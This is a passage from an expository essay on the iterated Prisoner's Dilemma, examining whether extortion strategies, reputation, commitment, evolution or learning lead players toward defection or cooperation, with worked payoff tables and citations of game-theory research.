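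In the alternating kind, the players take turns exploiting each other. Whoever was exploited in the last round defects in the next one, and the other cooperates. In the score-setting kind, neither player can change their own average, so every strategy is a best reply.

Among strategies that are best replies to themselves, those that sustain mutual defection aren't especially common. If a player continues mutual cooperation with certainty (p1 = 1) and picks the other three probabilities at random, the strategy has about a 43% chance of being a best reply to itself. The chance is about 10% if the player instead continues mutual defection with certainty (p4 = 0) and picks the other three at random. These figures don't determine which strategy rational players should choose, but they make it hard to treat mutual defection as the default outcome and cooperation as the exception.

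The table covers only pairs in which both players use the same strategy and care about their long-run average payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues note that very little is known about the full set of memory-one equilibria. Finding more equilibria can't help Young, because they would only add to the list.

Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) showed in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that cooperative equilibria also exist when players have longer memories. They found that "partner" strategies, which are never the first to defect and support full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium, exist in every repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and for every length of memory.

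Their clearest result is for the donation game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up c so that the other gains a larger amount b. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and Ann counts how often Bob has defected in the last three rounds. Her strategy is a partner strategy if she always cooperates when he hasn't defected, and cooperates with probability at most 8/9 after one defection, 7/9 after two and 2/3 after three. So she can be very forgiving, as long as Bob loses something each time he defects.

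*Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) extends the classification to games with more than two moves. It covers players who respond only to the opponent's last move, in games where each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own move and another that depends on the opponent's.

The donation game is the simplest case. Suppose Ann cooperates with probability y after Bob cooperates and z after he defects. He averages by − c if he always cooperates and bz if he always defects. With b = 3 and c = 1, this leaves three kinds of equilibrium:

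- The players cooperate if y = 1 and z is at most 2/3.
- They defect if z = 0 and y is at most 1/3.
- Each fixes the other's score if y exceeds z by exactly 1/3.

In general, Lesigang and colleagues found that each kind of equilibrium corresponds to a set of moves that the players use with each other. An opponent earns the same amount with any pattern of those moves, and no more by using others. A game with three moves, such as a donation game with an option to cooperate halfway, can therefore have up to seven kinds of equilibrium. Giving the players more moves adds equilibria without singling out defection.

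The theorem doesn't cover the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. It requires T + S to equal R + P, and here the sums are 5 and 4.

### Extort or cooperate?

Suppose Ann and Bob each choose once, at the start, between extortion with χ = 3 and full cooperation. The payoffs are their long-run averages, with Ann's first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob extorts |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 21/11, 41/11 |
| Ann extorts | 41/11, 21/11 | 1, 1 |

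The game is now Chicken rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Extorting a cooperator gives the highest payoff (3.73), followed by mutual cooperation (3), being extorted (1.91) and mutual extortion (1). Roemheld defines Chicken by this order, and theorists have used the game to study nuclear brinkmanship. Each player wants the other to back down, but would rather back down than have neither do so.

Mutual extortion gives both players the lowest payoff in the table, and either could get a higher payoff by cooperating instead. If Ann is sure that Bob will extort, she should cooperate. The belief that Young attributes to rational players therefore gives Ann a reason to give in to this kind of extortion rather than extort Bob in return.

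The table has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and in each, one player extorts and the other cooperates. In a third equilibrium, each player extorts with probability 4/9. Both then average about 2.52 and end up in mutual defection about 20% of the time.

So far the players have had only two strategies to choose from. The result changes when we add tit for tat, which starts by cooperating. The next table shows only Ann's average payoff.

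| | Bob extorts | Bob always cooperates | Bob uses tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann extorts | 1 | 3.73 | 1 |
| Ann always cooperates | 1.91 | 3 | 3 |
| Ann uses tit for tat | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If Bob uses tit for tat, Ann gets 3 if she cooperates or also uses tit for tat, but only 1 if she extorts. Two players who use tit for tat are therefore in equilibrium, and both get a fair share.

Ann has a reason to use tit for tat, even though in this table always cooperating is never worse for her and is better against an extortioner. Bob might always defect, and then tit for tat would earn her 1 while always cooperating would earn her nothing.

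Including always defect as a strategy also changes the unequal outcomes. If Bob always cooperates, Ann can earn 5 by always defecting, so extortion is no longer her best reply to him. Tit for tat by both players remains an equilibrium, and constant defection by both becomes one too.

### Why must each expect the other to extort?

Young's argument depends on the claim that each player must expect the other to extort. Ann is supposed to expect this because Bob is rational. But a rational Bob would extort only if that were his best choice given what he expects of Ann, and according to the argument, he expects her to extort. Each player's reason for extorting therefore assumes that the other will extort, which is what the argument is supposed to show.

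Expectations can be circular without being mistaken. Any equilibrium supports itself this way, and if each player expects the other to always defect, both are right to defect. But the same reasoning works equally well for tit for tat, so it can't show that players must expect constant defection instead. It fails for extortion strategies with a finite χ, because a player who expects such a strategy does best to cooperate.

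Part of the trouble may be that Young doesn't use "rational" in the standard game theory sense, in which a rational player cares only about their own score. He calls such a player naive. In his description, a player who becomes rational notices that the other is getting more and retaliates.

If Ann and Bob cared only about the difference between their scores, each round would be worth 5 to a player who exploited the other, −5 to the one who was exploited, and 0 to both if they made the same move. Defecting would then be best whatever the other did. But mutual cooperation would be worth no more to them than mutual defection, so they would have no dilemma.

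Caution is a better reason to choose from Young's class. A player who never falls behind the opponent always averages at least 1, the most that anyone can guarantee. A player who wants this guarantee would avoid always cooperating, which can earn 0, and even the generous strategy above, which averages only 0.78 against a constant defector. But tit for tat and grim trigger offer the same guarantee in the long run, and two cautious players who open with cooperation and use either strategy will earn 3 each.

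## Can an unequal, extorted split be an equilibrium?

An unequal split can be an equilibrium, but not if Ann uses an extortion strategy and Bob always cooperates. With χ = 3, Ann averages 41/11 and Bob averages 21/11. Bob is making his best reply, but Ann could average 5 by always defecting, because Bob never reacts to what she does. Raising the extortion factor doesn't remove this temptation, since she averages less than 13/3 however high it is.

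Press and Dyson avoid the problem by assuming that Ann's strategy is fixed. If she is free to change it, Bob has to give her a reason not to take more, and he can't do that with a memory-one strategy. To get his 21/11, he must cooperate after every round in which he cooperated, so once he starts cooperating he never defects again, however often Ann does. To notice that she is taking too much, he would have to keep count over many rounds.

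### The same payoffs from a fixed schedule

The players can get the same averages without randomness. Suppose they repeat an 11-round cycle in which both cooperate in seven rounds and only Bob cooperates in the other four. Ann averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11 and Bob averages (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11. If either departs from the schedule, both defect forever.

Ann can gain 2 points by defecting in a round meant for mutual cooperation, but she then loses at least 2 points in every later round. She therefore keeps to the schedule whenever δ is at least 1/2. Bob has to be more patient. He is most tempted to defect in a round of mutual cooperation just before one in which Ann will exploit him, because he can gain 2 points and avoid the coming loss. If the four rounds of exploitation are spread as evenly as possible, he keeps to the schedule when δ is at least about 0.78. If they come in a row, δ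 must be at least about 0.86.

Similar cycles reproduce what other extortion factors would yield against a full cooperator. The last column assumes that the bad rounds are spread evenly.

| Extortion factor | Rounds in which only Bob cooperates | Ann's average | Bob's average | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 4 in 11 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 8 in 17 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
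| 10 | 9 in 16 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.91 |

A greedier split requires more patience here because Bob has less to lose when cooperation ends. By contrast, milder extortion strategies exist only at higher discount factors.

When players discount the future, their scores differ slightly from these averages and depend on where the cycle starts. But (41/11, 21/11) is an efficient pair of payoffs, so by Mailath, Obara and Sekiguchi's result, some schedule gives exactly those discounted scores in equilibrium once δ reaches 5/7. The players don't have to rely on permanent defection. Very unequal payoffs can pass Farrell and Maskin's strong test for renegotiation.

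### Who extorts whom?

If Ann and Bob swap roles in the 11-round cycle, Bob averages 41/11 and Ann 21/11. At δ = 0.8, the swapped cycle is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as are constant cooperation and constant defection. The game's payoffs are symmetric, so they favour neither player.

The threat is also the same in both versions of the cycle: each player would defect forever if the other broke the schedule. Ann gets more in the first version only because both players expect a schedule that favours her. This is the folk theorem's familiar problem of too many equilibria, and extortion strategies don't solve it.

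Watching the players for a while wouldn't reveal much about which equilibrium they are in. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that perfect equilibrium puts almost no restriction on what players do over a finite part of an infinitely repeated game. For example, Ann could exploit Bob in each of the first 20 rounds and then cooperate with him forever. Bob would score 3δ²⁰, which is about 1.08 at δ = 0.95, so he would do slightly better by putting up with it than by defecting from the start. Someone who saw only those 20 rounds might wrongly conclude that Bob was irrational or that Ann always defects.

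### What could Ann gain by committing first?

Ann could get an unequal split in her favour if she could commit to a plan before the game, and Bob then saw the plan and chose his best reply. Economists call the player who commits first a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied the advantage of commitment in a market with two firms.

Commitment doesn't help Ann in a single round, because Bob's best reply is to defect whatever she commits to. She can do no better than defect and earn 1. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) notes that leadership also doesn't help if Bob sees her move before choosing his own.

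In a repeated game, Ann can commit to a plan that responds to Bob. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2022) calculates the highest average payoff a leader could hope for from any mix of outcomes, provided the follower gets at least what he could secure against her harshest threat. In this game, Bob can always secure 1. Ann therefore does best when both players cooperate in one third of the rounds and only Bob cooperates in the rest, which gives Ann an average of 13/3 and Bob 1.

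No plan can give Ann an average above 13/3, because three times her average plus twice Bob's can't exceed 15, and Bob can guarantee himself at least 1 by always defecting. At (13/3, 1), Bob has no reason to prefer her plan to constant defection, so Ann should offer him a little more. For example, leaving him 1.05 would give her 4.3.

Collina and colleagues focus on games with a known number of rounds, where two players without the power to commit would defect throughout. Their method gives the following plan for 100 rounds:

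| Rounds | Ann | Bob | Ann's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–66 | Defects | Cooperates | 330 | 0 |
| 67–99 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

If Bob departs from the plan, Ann defects for the rest of the game. He earns 104 by following it and 100 by always defecting, so he accepts, and Ann averages 4.29 per round. The order matters because Bob's rewards come at the end, and he would lose them by departing early. Ann has to cooperate in round 100 even though Bob will defect, and if she were free to change her mind, she would defect too. Bob would foresee this, and the plan would unravel from the last round as usual.

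*Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games* (Zuo and Tang, 2015) had already shown how to compute the best commitment for a game with no last round. According to Collina and colleagues, the leader's best payoff in such a game equals the upper limit they calculate.

As χ grows, the payoffs from extorting a full cooperator also approach (13/3, 1). A committed extortioner who remembers only one round can therefore get almost as much as a leader who could commit to any plan. She also has an advantage over the leader with a schedule, because Bob can learn what she wants by trial and error. She responds when he starts cooperating again. Under the schedule, a single mistake ends cooperation for good, so Bob has to know the schedule in advance.

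But Bob would like to commit first too. If he commits to grim trigger before Ann chooses, for instance, she can't average more than 3. If both commit to extortion at the same time, they end up in mutual defection. The power to commit explains an unequal split only if just one player has it or one can use it first.

### Reputation against a series of opponents

Even if Ann cannot bind herself, Bob might suspect that she is a player who never gives in, and she could try to encourage that suspicion. Kreps and colleagues used this kind of uncertainty about a player to explain cooperation in games of known length. If Bob had to accept bad terms in every equilibrium because of a small suspicion, Ann's reputation could replace a binding commitment.

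In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) studied a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but sees all earlier play. Suppose the opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always makes the single-round move she would most like to commit to. Fudenberg and Levine proved that if she is patient enough, every Nash equilibrium then gives her at least close to the payoff she would get by committing to that move.

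Mailath (2007) explains why in *Reputation Effects*, using the example of a firm that chooses high or low effort. Customers want the expensive product if effort is high and the cheap one if it is low.

| | Customer buys expensive | Customer buys cheap |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If everyone knows the firm's payoffs, low effort forever is an equilibrium, and the firm earns 1. Now suppose customers think the firm might be a type that always makes a high effort. Each time the firm makes a high effort when customers expect a low one, they become more confident that it is that type. This can happen only a limited number of times before they start buying the expensive product. A patient firm loses little by waiting, so no equilibrium gives it much less than 2.

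The theorem applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma but doesn't guarantee Ann more than she can already secure. An opponent who plays once will always defect, so her best single-round commitment is to defect too, and she can get the 1 point this earns without a reputation. A reputation for a more complicated strategy wouldn't help. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) points out that a short-lived opponent cares only about the move he faces now. He won't be there for Ann's later rewards or punishments, so she can't use them to extort him.

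Where a reputation has value, it may be fragile. In *The fragility of reputation effects*, Vong (2026) allows opponents to be unsure how the signals they observe relate to the long-lived player's actions. If opponents are even slightly, and mistakenly, sceptical that commitment explains those signals, this can eliminate the benefit of a reputation.

### Reputation against one lasting opponent

An opponent who stays in the game can be rewarded and punished, but he is also harder to convince. Mailath and Samuelson give an example, adapted from work by Klaus Schmidt, in which a player always makes the move she wants to be known for and still gets little from it. Her opponent's best reply would give each of them 10, but he chooses it only every other round. In the remaining rounds, he makes a move that gives him 9 and hurts her.

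He alternates because he thinks there is a 10% chance that she would punish him permanently for always choosing the better reply. Alternating earns him about 9.5 a round on average. He expects at most 9.1 from always choosing the better reply, given a 90% chance of earning 10 a round and a 10% chance of earning at most 1. He has learned how she plays when he alternates, but since he never tries the better reply every time, he never finds out that she wouldn't have punished him for it.

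Schmidt proved in 1993 that this problem disappears in games of "conflicting interests", where a player's best single-round commitment holds the opponent to his minimax value. No hidden punishment can be worse for the opponent than what he already expects. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition, since Ann's best single-round commitment is to defect, which holds Bob to a payoff of 1. But the theorem again guarantees Ann only about 1.

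To get more, Ann needs a reputation for demanding cooperation and punishing refusal. Evans and Thomas (1997), in *Reputation and Experimentation in Repeated Games with Two Long-Run Players*, found a kind of reputation that works. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob would have to think that Ann might be a player who follows a rule like this one:

- She demands a schedule that gives her almost 13/3 and Bob slightly more than 1.
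- The first time Bob departs from it, she defects for one round and then resumes the schedule.
- After his second departure she defects for two rounds, after his third for three rounds, and so on.

A rational Ann can imitate this player. Bob sees the punishment each time he refuses, so the threat doesn't stay hidden as it did in Schmidt's example. The punishments also keep getting longer, so if Bob is patient enough to care about them, he eventually does better by complying.

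Mailath and Samuelson state the resulting theorem. If Bob is sufficiently patient and Ann is sufficiently more patient than he is, then in every Nash equilibrium she gets close to the highest feasible payoff that leaves him at least his minimax value, which here is a payoff of 13/3 for Ann. This rules out constant defection, the equal split and every arrangement in which Bob gets the larger share.

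This is much better support for extortion than anything in the theory of extortion strategies, but it depends on two demanding assumptions.

Ann needs enough extra patience that the rounds she spends building her reputation barely affect her score. If Bob gives in only after his tenth departure, she has punished him for 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 rounds. If those rounds came at the start, they would make up 42% of the weight in her score at δ = 0.99, but only about 0.5% at δ = 0.9999.

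Bob must also think that Ann might be a player whose punishments grow without limit. Such a player has to remember how many times Bob has offended, which no machine with a finite number of states can do. Even if Bob thinks that Ann might be using any finite machine, he may not have considered the kind of player the theorem requires. Nor is it enough for him to suspect an ordinary extortion strategy, because it remembers only the last round and never makes its punishments harsher. Mailath and Samuelson say that the field needs a better account of which kinds of committed player are likely.

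When mistakes are possible, simpler punishments can be enough. In work that Mailath and Samuelson describe, Marco Celentani and colleagues studied games in which players see only noisy signals of each other's moves. Bob sometimes seems to deviate when he didn't intend to, so he learns how Ann responds to deviations. She can commit to a finite plan that she repeats, with punishments of limited length. Noise therefore helps a patient player build a reputation for making demands, even though it prevents an extortion strategy from guaranteeing that its user stays ahead.

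### Reputation between equally patient players

Ann and Bob can't both be guaranteed almost 13/3, because their average payoffs can't add up to more than 6. A theorem that guarantees this much to one of them therefore has to make different assumptions about each player. Evans and Thomas assume that Ann is far more patient than Bob, but in the standard repeated Prisoner's Dilemma both players have the same discount factor.

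Chan (2000), in *On the Non-Existence of Reputation Effects in Two-Person Infinitely-Repeated Games*, showed that reputation may be worthless. Bob knows that a rational Ann would imitate a committed player, so he may test her with moves that lower her payoff from imitating. If she were demanding an unequal schedule, he could defect while she waited for him to comply. If the players are about equally patient and Bob initially thinks a committed player is very unlikely, the test can last so long that Ann gains nothing by passing it. Chan proved that the folk theorem still holds for equally patient players even if each has a little private information about their own type.

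Chan's folk theorem has two exceptions, according to *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests* (Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer, 2005). One is a game in which the committed player always makes a dominant move. This exception covers a suspicion that Ann might always defect, but a player with a reputation for constant defection can expect a payoff of only 1.

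The other exception is a game of "strictly conflicting interests", where the opponent's best reply to the committed player's move gives him only his minimax value and gives her the highest payoff she could get without pushing him below it. Cripps and colleagues proved that a reputation does work in these games when both players are equally patient. The game between a newcomer and a monopolist who threatens a price war meets the condition, because the newcomer's best reply is to stay out, which earns the newcomer 0 and the monopolist the maximum of 300. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't meet it, because if Ann always defects, Bob's best reply holds him to 1, as required, but Ann also gets 1 instead of 13/3.

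The theorem also requires that only one player might be committed. If both might be, and each could profit from such a reputation, Cripps and colleagues expect a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give in.

They also describe work by Dilip Abreu and David Pearce on repeated games in which either player might be committed. Abreu and Pearce assume that once both players have revealed that neither is committed, only one equilibrium can follow. They argue that the players' payoffs should then match a bargaining solution that Nash proposed. In that solution, each player chooses a threat, and the two then agree on the split that gives the highest product of their gains over what the threats would give them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both threaten to defect. The equal split gives each player a gain of 2, for a product of 4, while the split from extortion at χ = 3 has a product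 of only about 2.5. The solution is therefore for both players to cooperate and earn 3 each.

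## Do evolution and learning favour extortion or defection?

Reasoning alone doesn't lead patient players to defect, but selection or learning still might. In an evolutionary model, the members of a population play each other, and strategies that earn higher average payoffs become more common. In a learning model, players adjust their strategies over time to raise their payoffs. Both follow Nash's "mass-action" idea, since players don't have to work out what a rational opponent would do.

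### Winning matches and scoring points

Extortioners win matches, but success in a large population depends on average score, and extortioners score only 1 against each other.

In the tournament reported in Stewart and Plotkin's *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), an extortion strategy won many matches but scored very low. In Press and Dyson's exchange with their commentators, Dyson noted that a generous strategy scored high but won few matches. He inferred that the best strategy for the outcome was the worst for evolution, and that "defection wins". But evolutionary models normally use scores, not matches won, to determine which strategies spread, so the tournament is better evidence for generosity.

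Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reran this tournament and then held one with 204 strategies. The table shows some results from the larger tournament.

| Strategy | Rank by score | Points per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scorer | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
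| Generous, factor 2 | 31 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
| Tit for tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 88 | 2.62 | 10% | 12% |
| Extortion, χ = 2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

The top-scoring strategies cooperated with each other but sometimes extorted weaker opponents, which requires telling opponents apart. When Knight and colleagues used the scores to simulate an evolving population, only high-ranking strategies survived. Selective extortion can therefore succeed as long as there are weak opponents to exploit, whereas strategies that extorted everyone did badly.

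### Why extortioners don't take over

Suppose everyone in a population of M players uses the same extortion strategy except Bob, who always cooperates. Bob earns a surplus of s above 1 in each of his M − 1 matches. Each extortioner earns a surplus of χs against Bob and none against the others, for an average of χs/(M − 1). Bob therefore earns more than they do whenever M is greater than 1 + χ.

With χ = 3 and 100 players, Bob averages 1.91 and the extortioners about 1.03, although each extortioner outscores him in their match. The same argument works for any newcomer who earns more than 1 against an extortioner.

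In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) reached the same conclusion for extortion strategies with any finite χ. Their main simulations used a score-setting strategy, which holds every opponent's average score to 2. It averages about 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift and so wins every match, but win-stay, lose-shift players average 3 with each other. The win-stay, lose-shift players drove the score-setters to extinction from every starting mix that Adami and Hintze tried.

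*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) studies competition between an extortion strategy and four familiar ones. It uses the donation game, but the pairwise results are the same with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows these results for χ = 3, assuming tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift open with cooperation.

| Rival strategy | Extortioner's average against it | Its average against the extortioner | Its average against itself | Result in a large population |
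|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither has an advantage |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 3 | Tit for tat spreads |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3 | Win-stay, lose-shift spreads |
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 | Both survive, with 4/9 extorting |

The mixture in the last row, where everyone averages about 2.52, doesn't last if defectors can enter, because a player who always defects would average 3.22.

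Hilbe and colleagues report that no Nash equilibrium among the five strategies includes the extortioner. This leaves out a trivial case, a minority of extortioners among constant defectors, where everyone earns 1 and nobody can gain by switching. But tit for tat can invade such a population, because its users also earn 1 against everyone else and earn more against each other.

*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) still describes extortionate strategies as evolutionarily unstable.

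### How extortion can help cooperation start

Extortioners can nevertheless help a population escape from defection. A lone win-stay, lose-shift player among constant defectors averages 0.5, while the defectors average about 1. Among extortioners, the same player averages 1.45, more than the extortioners do. Because extortioners and defectors both earn 1 when they meet, extortioners can become common among defectors by chance, and win-stay, lose-shift can then spread.

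In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, a population limited to the strategies always defect and win-stay, lose-shift spent most of its time defecting. Adding either extortioners or tit for tat shifted the balance towards win-stay, lose-shift. Extortion was never the most common strategy.

The last step depends on the payoffs. In the donation game, win-stay, lose-shift is secure once established if the benefit of cooperation is more than twice its cost. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is not. Constant defectors earn as much against its users as the users earn with each other, and they earn more against other defectors than the users do, so even a small group of defectors has an advantage.

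Whether evolution favours extortion also depends on population size. In a population of two, a player can get ahead only by outscoring the other, so never falling behind is an advantage. When Hilbe and colleagues allowed every memory-one strategy, selection favoured extortion in very small populations, but not above about ten players with the payoffs they used. Larger populations also earned higher average payoffs.

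### Extortion between two populations

Extortion does much better when extortioners and their victims belong to separate populations, because the extortioners never play each other. Hilbe and colleagues considered hosts that each play against the group of symbionts living inside them.

Extortion by hosts can last if symbionts evolve much faster than hosts. Once the symbionts always cooperate, a host would earn more by always defecting than by extorting, but its symbionts would soon defect too. A host that extorts keeps giving its symbionts a reason to cooperate.

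When both populations evolved at the same speed in the simulations, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, the hosts evolved extortion strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Biologists call this advantage of slow evolution the Red King effect. Evolving slowly works like being able to commit to a strategy, since the faster side adapts to whatever the slower side does.

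This is the strongest evolutionary case for extortion. The victims cooperate, as Press and Dyson's theory predicts for a player who adapts to a fixed extortioner, so it doesn't lead to mutual defection.

### Extortioners who recognise their own kind

Extortioners in a single population could avoid their main weakness by cooperating with each other and extorting only outsiders. Adami and Hintze modelled this with a visible tag, again using their score-setting strategy. Tagged players average 3 against each other and 0.75 against a constant defector, who averages 2 against them. Tagged players outgrow constant defectors once they make up more than 20% of the population.

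If the defectors also recognise and cooperate with their own kind, the tagged players need more than 69%. The same calculation gives lower thresholds for an extortion strategy, because it never earns less than 1 against a defector.

| Rivals | Share that tagged score-setters need | Share that tagged extortioners need |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 20% | Any share above zero |
| Defect only against outsiders | 69% | 50% |

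Recognition therefore makes extortion viable, but it also gives other players a reason to fake the tag. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arthur Robson analysed this problem in 1990 for players who exchange a signal before a single round. A small group who cooperate only with those who give the signal can take over a population of defectors, but then a newcomer can give the signal and defect. Adami and Hintze expect a similar arms race, in which victims copy the tag or develop longer memories.

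Players can also recognise each other by their moves. In a 2004 tournament, a team from the University of Southampton entered more than half of the 223 strategies. Its strategies identified each other through a coded sequence of opening moves. Most of them then let a "master" strategy exploit them, and the master won. This wouldn't work for long in an evolving population, because the exploited strategies would die out and leave the master without victims.

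### Why generosity does well

A constant defector averages 1.89 against a player using the generous strategy (1, 9/16, 1/2, 1/8), who averages 0.78. But generous players average 3 with each other, so they do better overall than defectors as long as defectors make up less than five sixths of the population. Generous players also do better than extortioners with χ = 3 at any mix of the two, because they earn more than extortioners do both against generous players (3 versus 2.2) and against extortioners (1.4 versus 1).

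Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out how generous a strategy can safely be. They call a strategy robust in a population of N players if no single mutant has more than a 1/N chance of eventually taking over, which is the chance it would have if strategies made no difference to success. Their result assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect whom players imitate.

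Let k be the generous player's shortfall from 3 divided by the opponent's, so that k is 2 for the strategy above. A generous strategy is robust if

k ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1).

The limit is 1 for two players, which rules out generosity. It rises to about 1.73 for ten players and 1.97 for a hundred, and approaches 2 as the population grows.

The limit of 2 comes from comparing payoffs when mutants make up a third of a large population. Under weak selection, this comparison determines whether evolution favours the mutants. Suppose that when a mutant meets a generous player, the mutant's payoff falls short of 3 by u and the generous player's by ku. Mutants earn at most 3 with each other, and two thirds of their matches are against generous players, so their average shortfall is at least 2u/3. Generous players earn 3 with each other and meet mutants in a third of their matches, so their average shortfall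 is ku/3. They therefore earn more than the mutants if k is below 2.

Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players each, starting with extortion strategies and allowing only zero-determinant strategies as mutants. The populations moved from extortion to generosity. In simulations that allowed every memory-one strategy, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. This shows that selection strongly favoured these strategies, while it worked against extortion. Populations may still have spent most of their time elsewhere, because the robust generous strategies occupy a tiny part of the whole range.

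### Is any strategy evolutionarily stable?

By the definition Volij used, no strategy in the infinitely repeated game is evolutionarily stable if players care only about payoffs. Every strategy has neutral mutants, which differ from it only after histories that never occur when they play it or themselves. These mutants earn the same payoffs, so selection doesn't remove them. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits proofs that no strategy is stable to Boyd and Lorberbaum and to Farrell and Ware. Volij's model avoids the problem because its complexity costs break the ties in payoff.

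In Volij's model, neutral mutants let defectors invade cooperative populations. Neutral mutants can also let cooperators invade a population of constant defectors. A version of tit for tat that starts by defecting behaves exactly like the defectors around it, so it can spread by drift. In the long run, an unconditional cooperator averages 3 against these newcomers and 0 against constant defectors. Once the newcomers make up more than a third of the population, a cooperator earns more than they do.

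Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak used a weaker standard, under which a small enough invasion must never drive the original strategy to extinction. Neutral mutants may survive, but they must not do better than the original strategy. When players are patient enough, stable strategies exist for every level of cooperation, from none to complete. As with the folk theorem, this leaves too many outcomes to choose among.

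Bendor and Swistak then asked how large an invasion each strategy can withstand. No strategy can resist every invading group as large as the original population. But as δ approaches 1, a strategy that never defects first and always retaliates immediately can resist any group up to nearly that size. They also proved that any strategy this robust must cooperate in all but a finite number of rounds when two of its users play each other.

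Constant defection is much easier to displace. At δ = 0.9, once tit-for-tat players make up about 6% of the population, they outgrow constant defectors. The calculation is the same as for grim trigger in the test of risk dominance.

These results don't predict what a population will do over a very long time. Many small, successive invasions can wear down a strategy that would survive any one of them. Mistakes also change the ranking.

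In the simulations described by the Stanford Encyclopedia, the outcome depends heavily on which strategies are allowed to compete. In 1992 Nowak and Sigmund allowed only strategies that react to the opponent's last move, with some randomness. Most populations ended in constant defection, but when one starting strategy was close to tit for tat, a more forgiving version of it eventually took over. In 1993 they allowed strategies that respond to both players' last moves, and 90% of runs reached steady cooperation, usually through something close to win-stay, lose-shift. Bruce Linster used simple, error-free strategies, and grim trigger usually became the most common.

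### Two selfish learners usually end up defecting

The best evidence that an adaptive process favours defection comes from pairs of selfish learners. McAvoy and colleagues simulated two players who started with random memory-one strategies in a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Each player repeatedly considered a small random change to their strategy and adopted it only if it raised their own payoff. Each run ended when neither player had accepted a change for 10,000 steps. Of 100,000 runs, about 6% ended in mutual cooperation and most ended in mutual defection.

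A simpler case helps explain why. Suppose Bob responds only to Ann's last move, cooperating with probability y after she cooperates and z after she defects. Each extra time Ann cooperates, she loses c but raises Bob's chance of cooperating by y − z, which gains her b(y − z) on average. Cooperating more therefore raises her payoff only if y − z is greater than c/b, here one half. If Bob picks y and z at random, the chance of this is only one in eight. Ann will usually learn to cooperate less, and if she stops responding to Bob, he has no reason to cooperate either.

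The outcome changes if one of the two players uses what McAvoy and colleagues call fairness-mediated team learning. This learner mostly tries to raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and to reduce the difference when they are far apart. Most pairs then end up cooperating, even if the other player remains selfish.

When both players defect, their payoffs are equal, and the fair-minded learner starts to cooperate occasionally. This lowers the learner's payoff at first, but by cooperating conditionally it can make cooperation profitable for the selfish partner, who then cooperates more too.

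Learners need to care about both the total payoff and fairness. A learner who cares only about the total ends up cooperating unconditionally while the partner defects. One who cares only about fairness tends to reach equal but low payoffs. Learners who combine fairness with selfishness do about as badly as those who are only selfish.

McAvoy and colleagues also made the two learning rules compete. If players judged a rule after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won. If they judged it after about 60 steps, the fair-minded rule won, even when only one player in a thousand used it at the start. Selfish learning can therefore be a poor way to serve one's own long-run interest. However, the competition included only these two rules, and a third might exploit the fair-minded one.

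### Selfish learners in a large population

Learners don't have to care about fairness if there are many of them and they learn at different speeds. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulated 2,500 selfish learners who respond only to the opponent's last move, with the benefit of cooperating set at twice the cost. At each step, every learner plays all the others, then shifts its strategy in the direction that raises its own average payoff fastest.

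When the learners adjusted at the same rate, they all ended up defecting. When their rates varied widely, they moved towards generous tit for tat, which here means cooperating almost always after cooperation and about half the time after defection.

At first, both populations stop forgiving defection because the random starting strategies make cooperation unprofitable. In the mixed population, some slow learners keep returning cooperation while the others change. Once forgiveness is gone, these learners are highly responsive, which makes it worthwhile for others to cooperate with them. Forgiveness then returns until y − z equals c/b. At that point, players can't change their own payoffs by cooperating more or less, so the population has reached a score-setting strategy that gives everyone nearly the full reward for cooperation.

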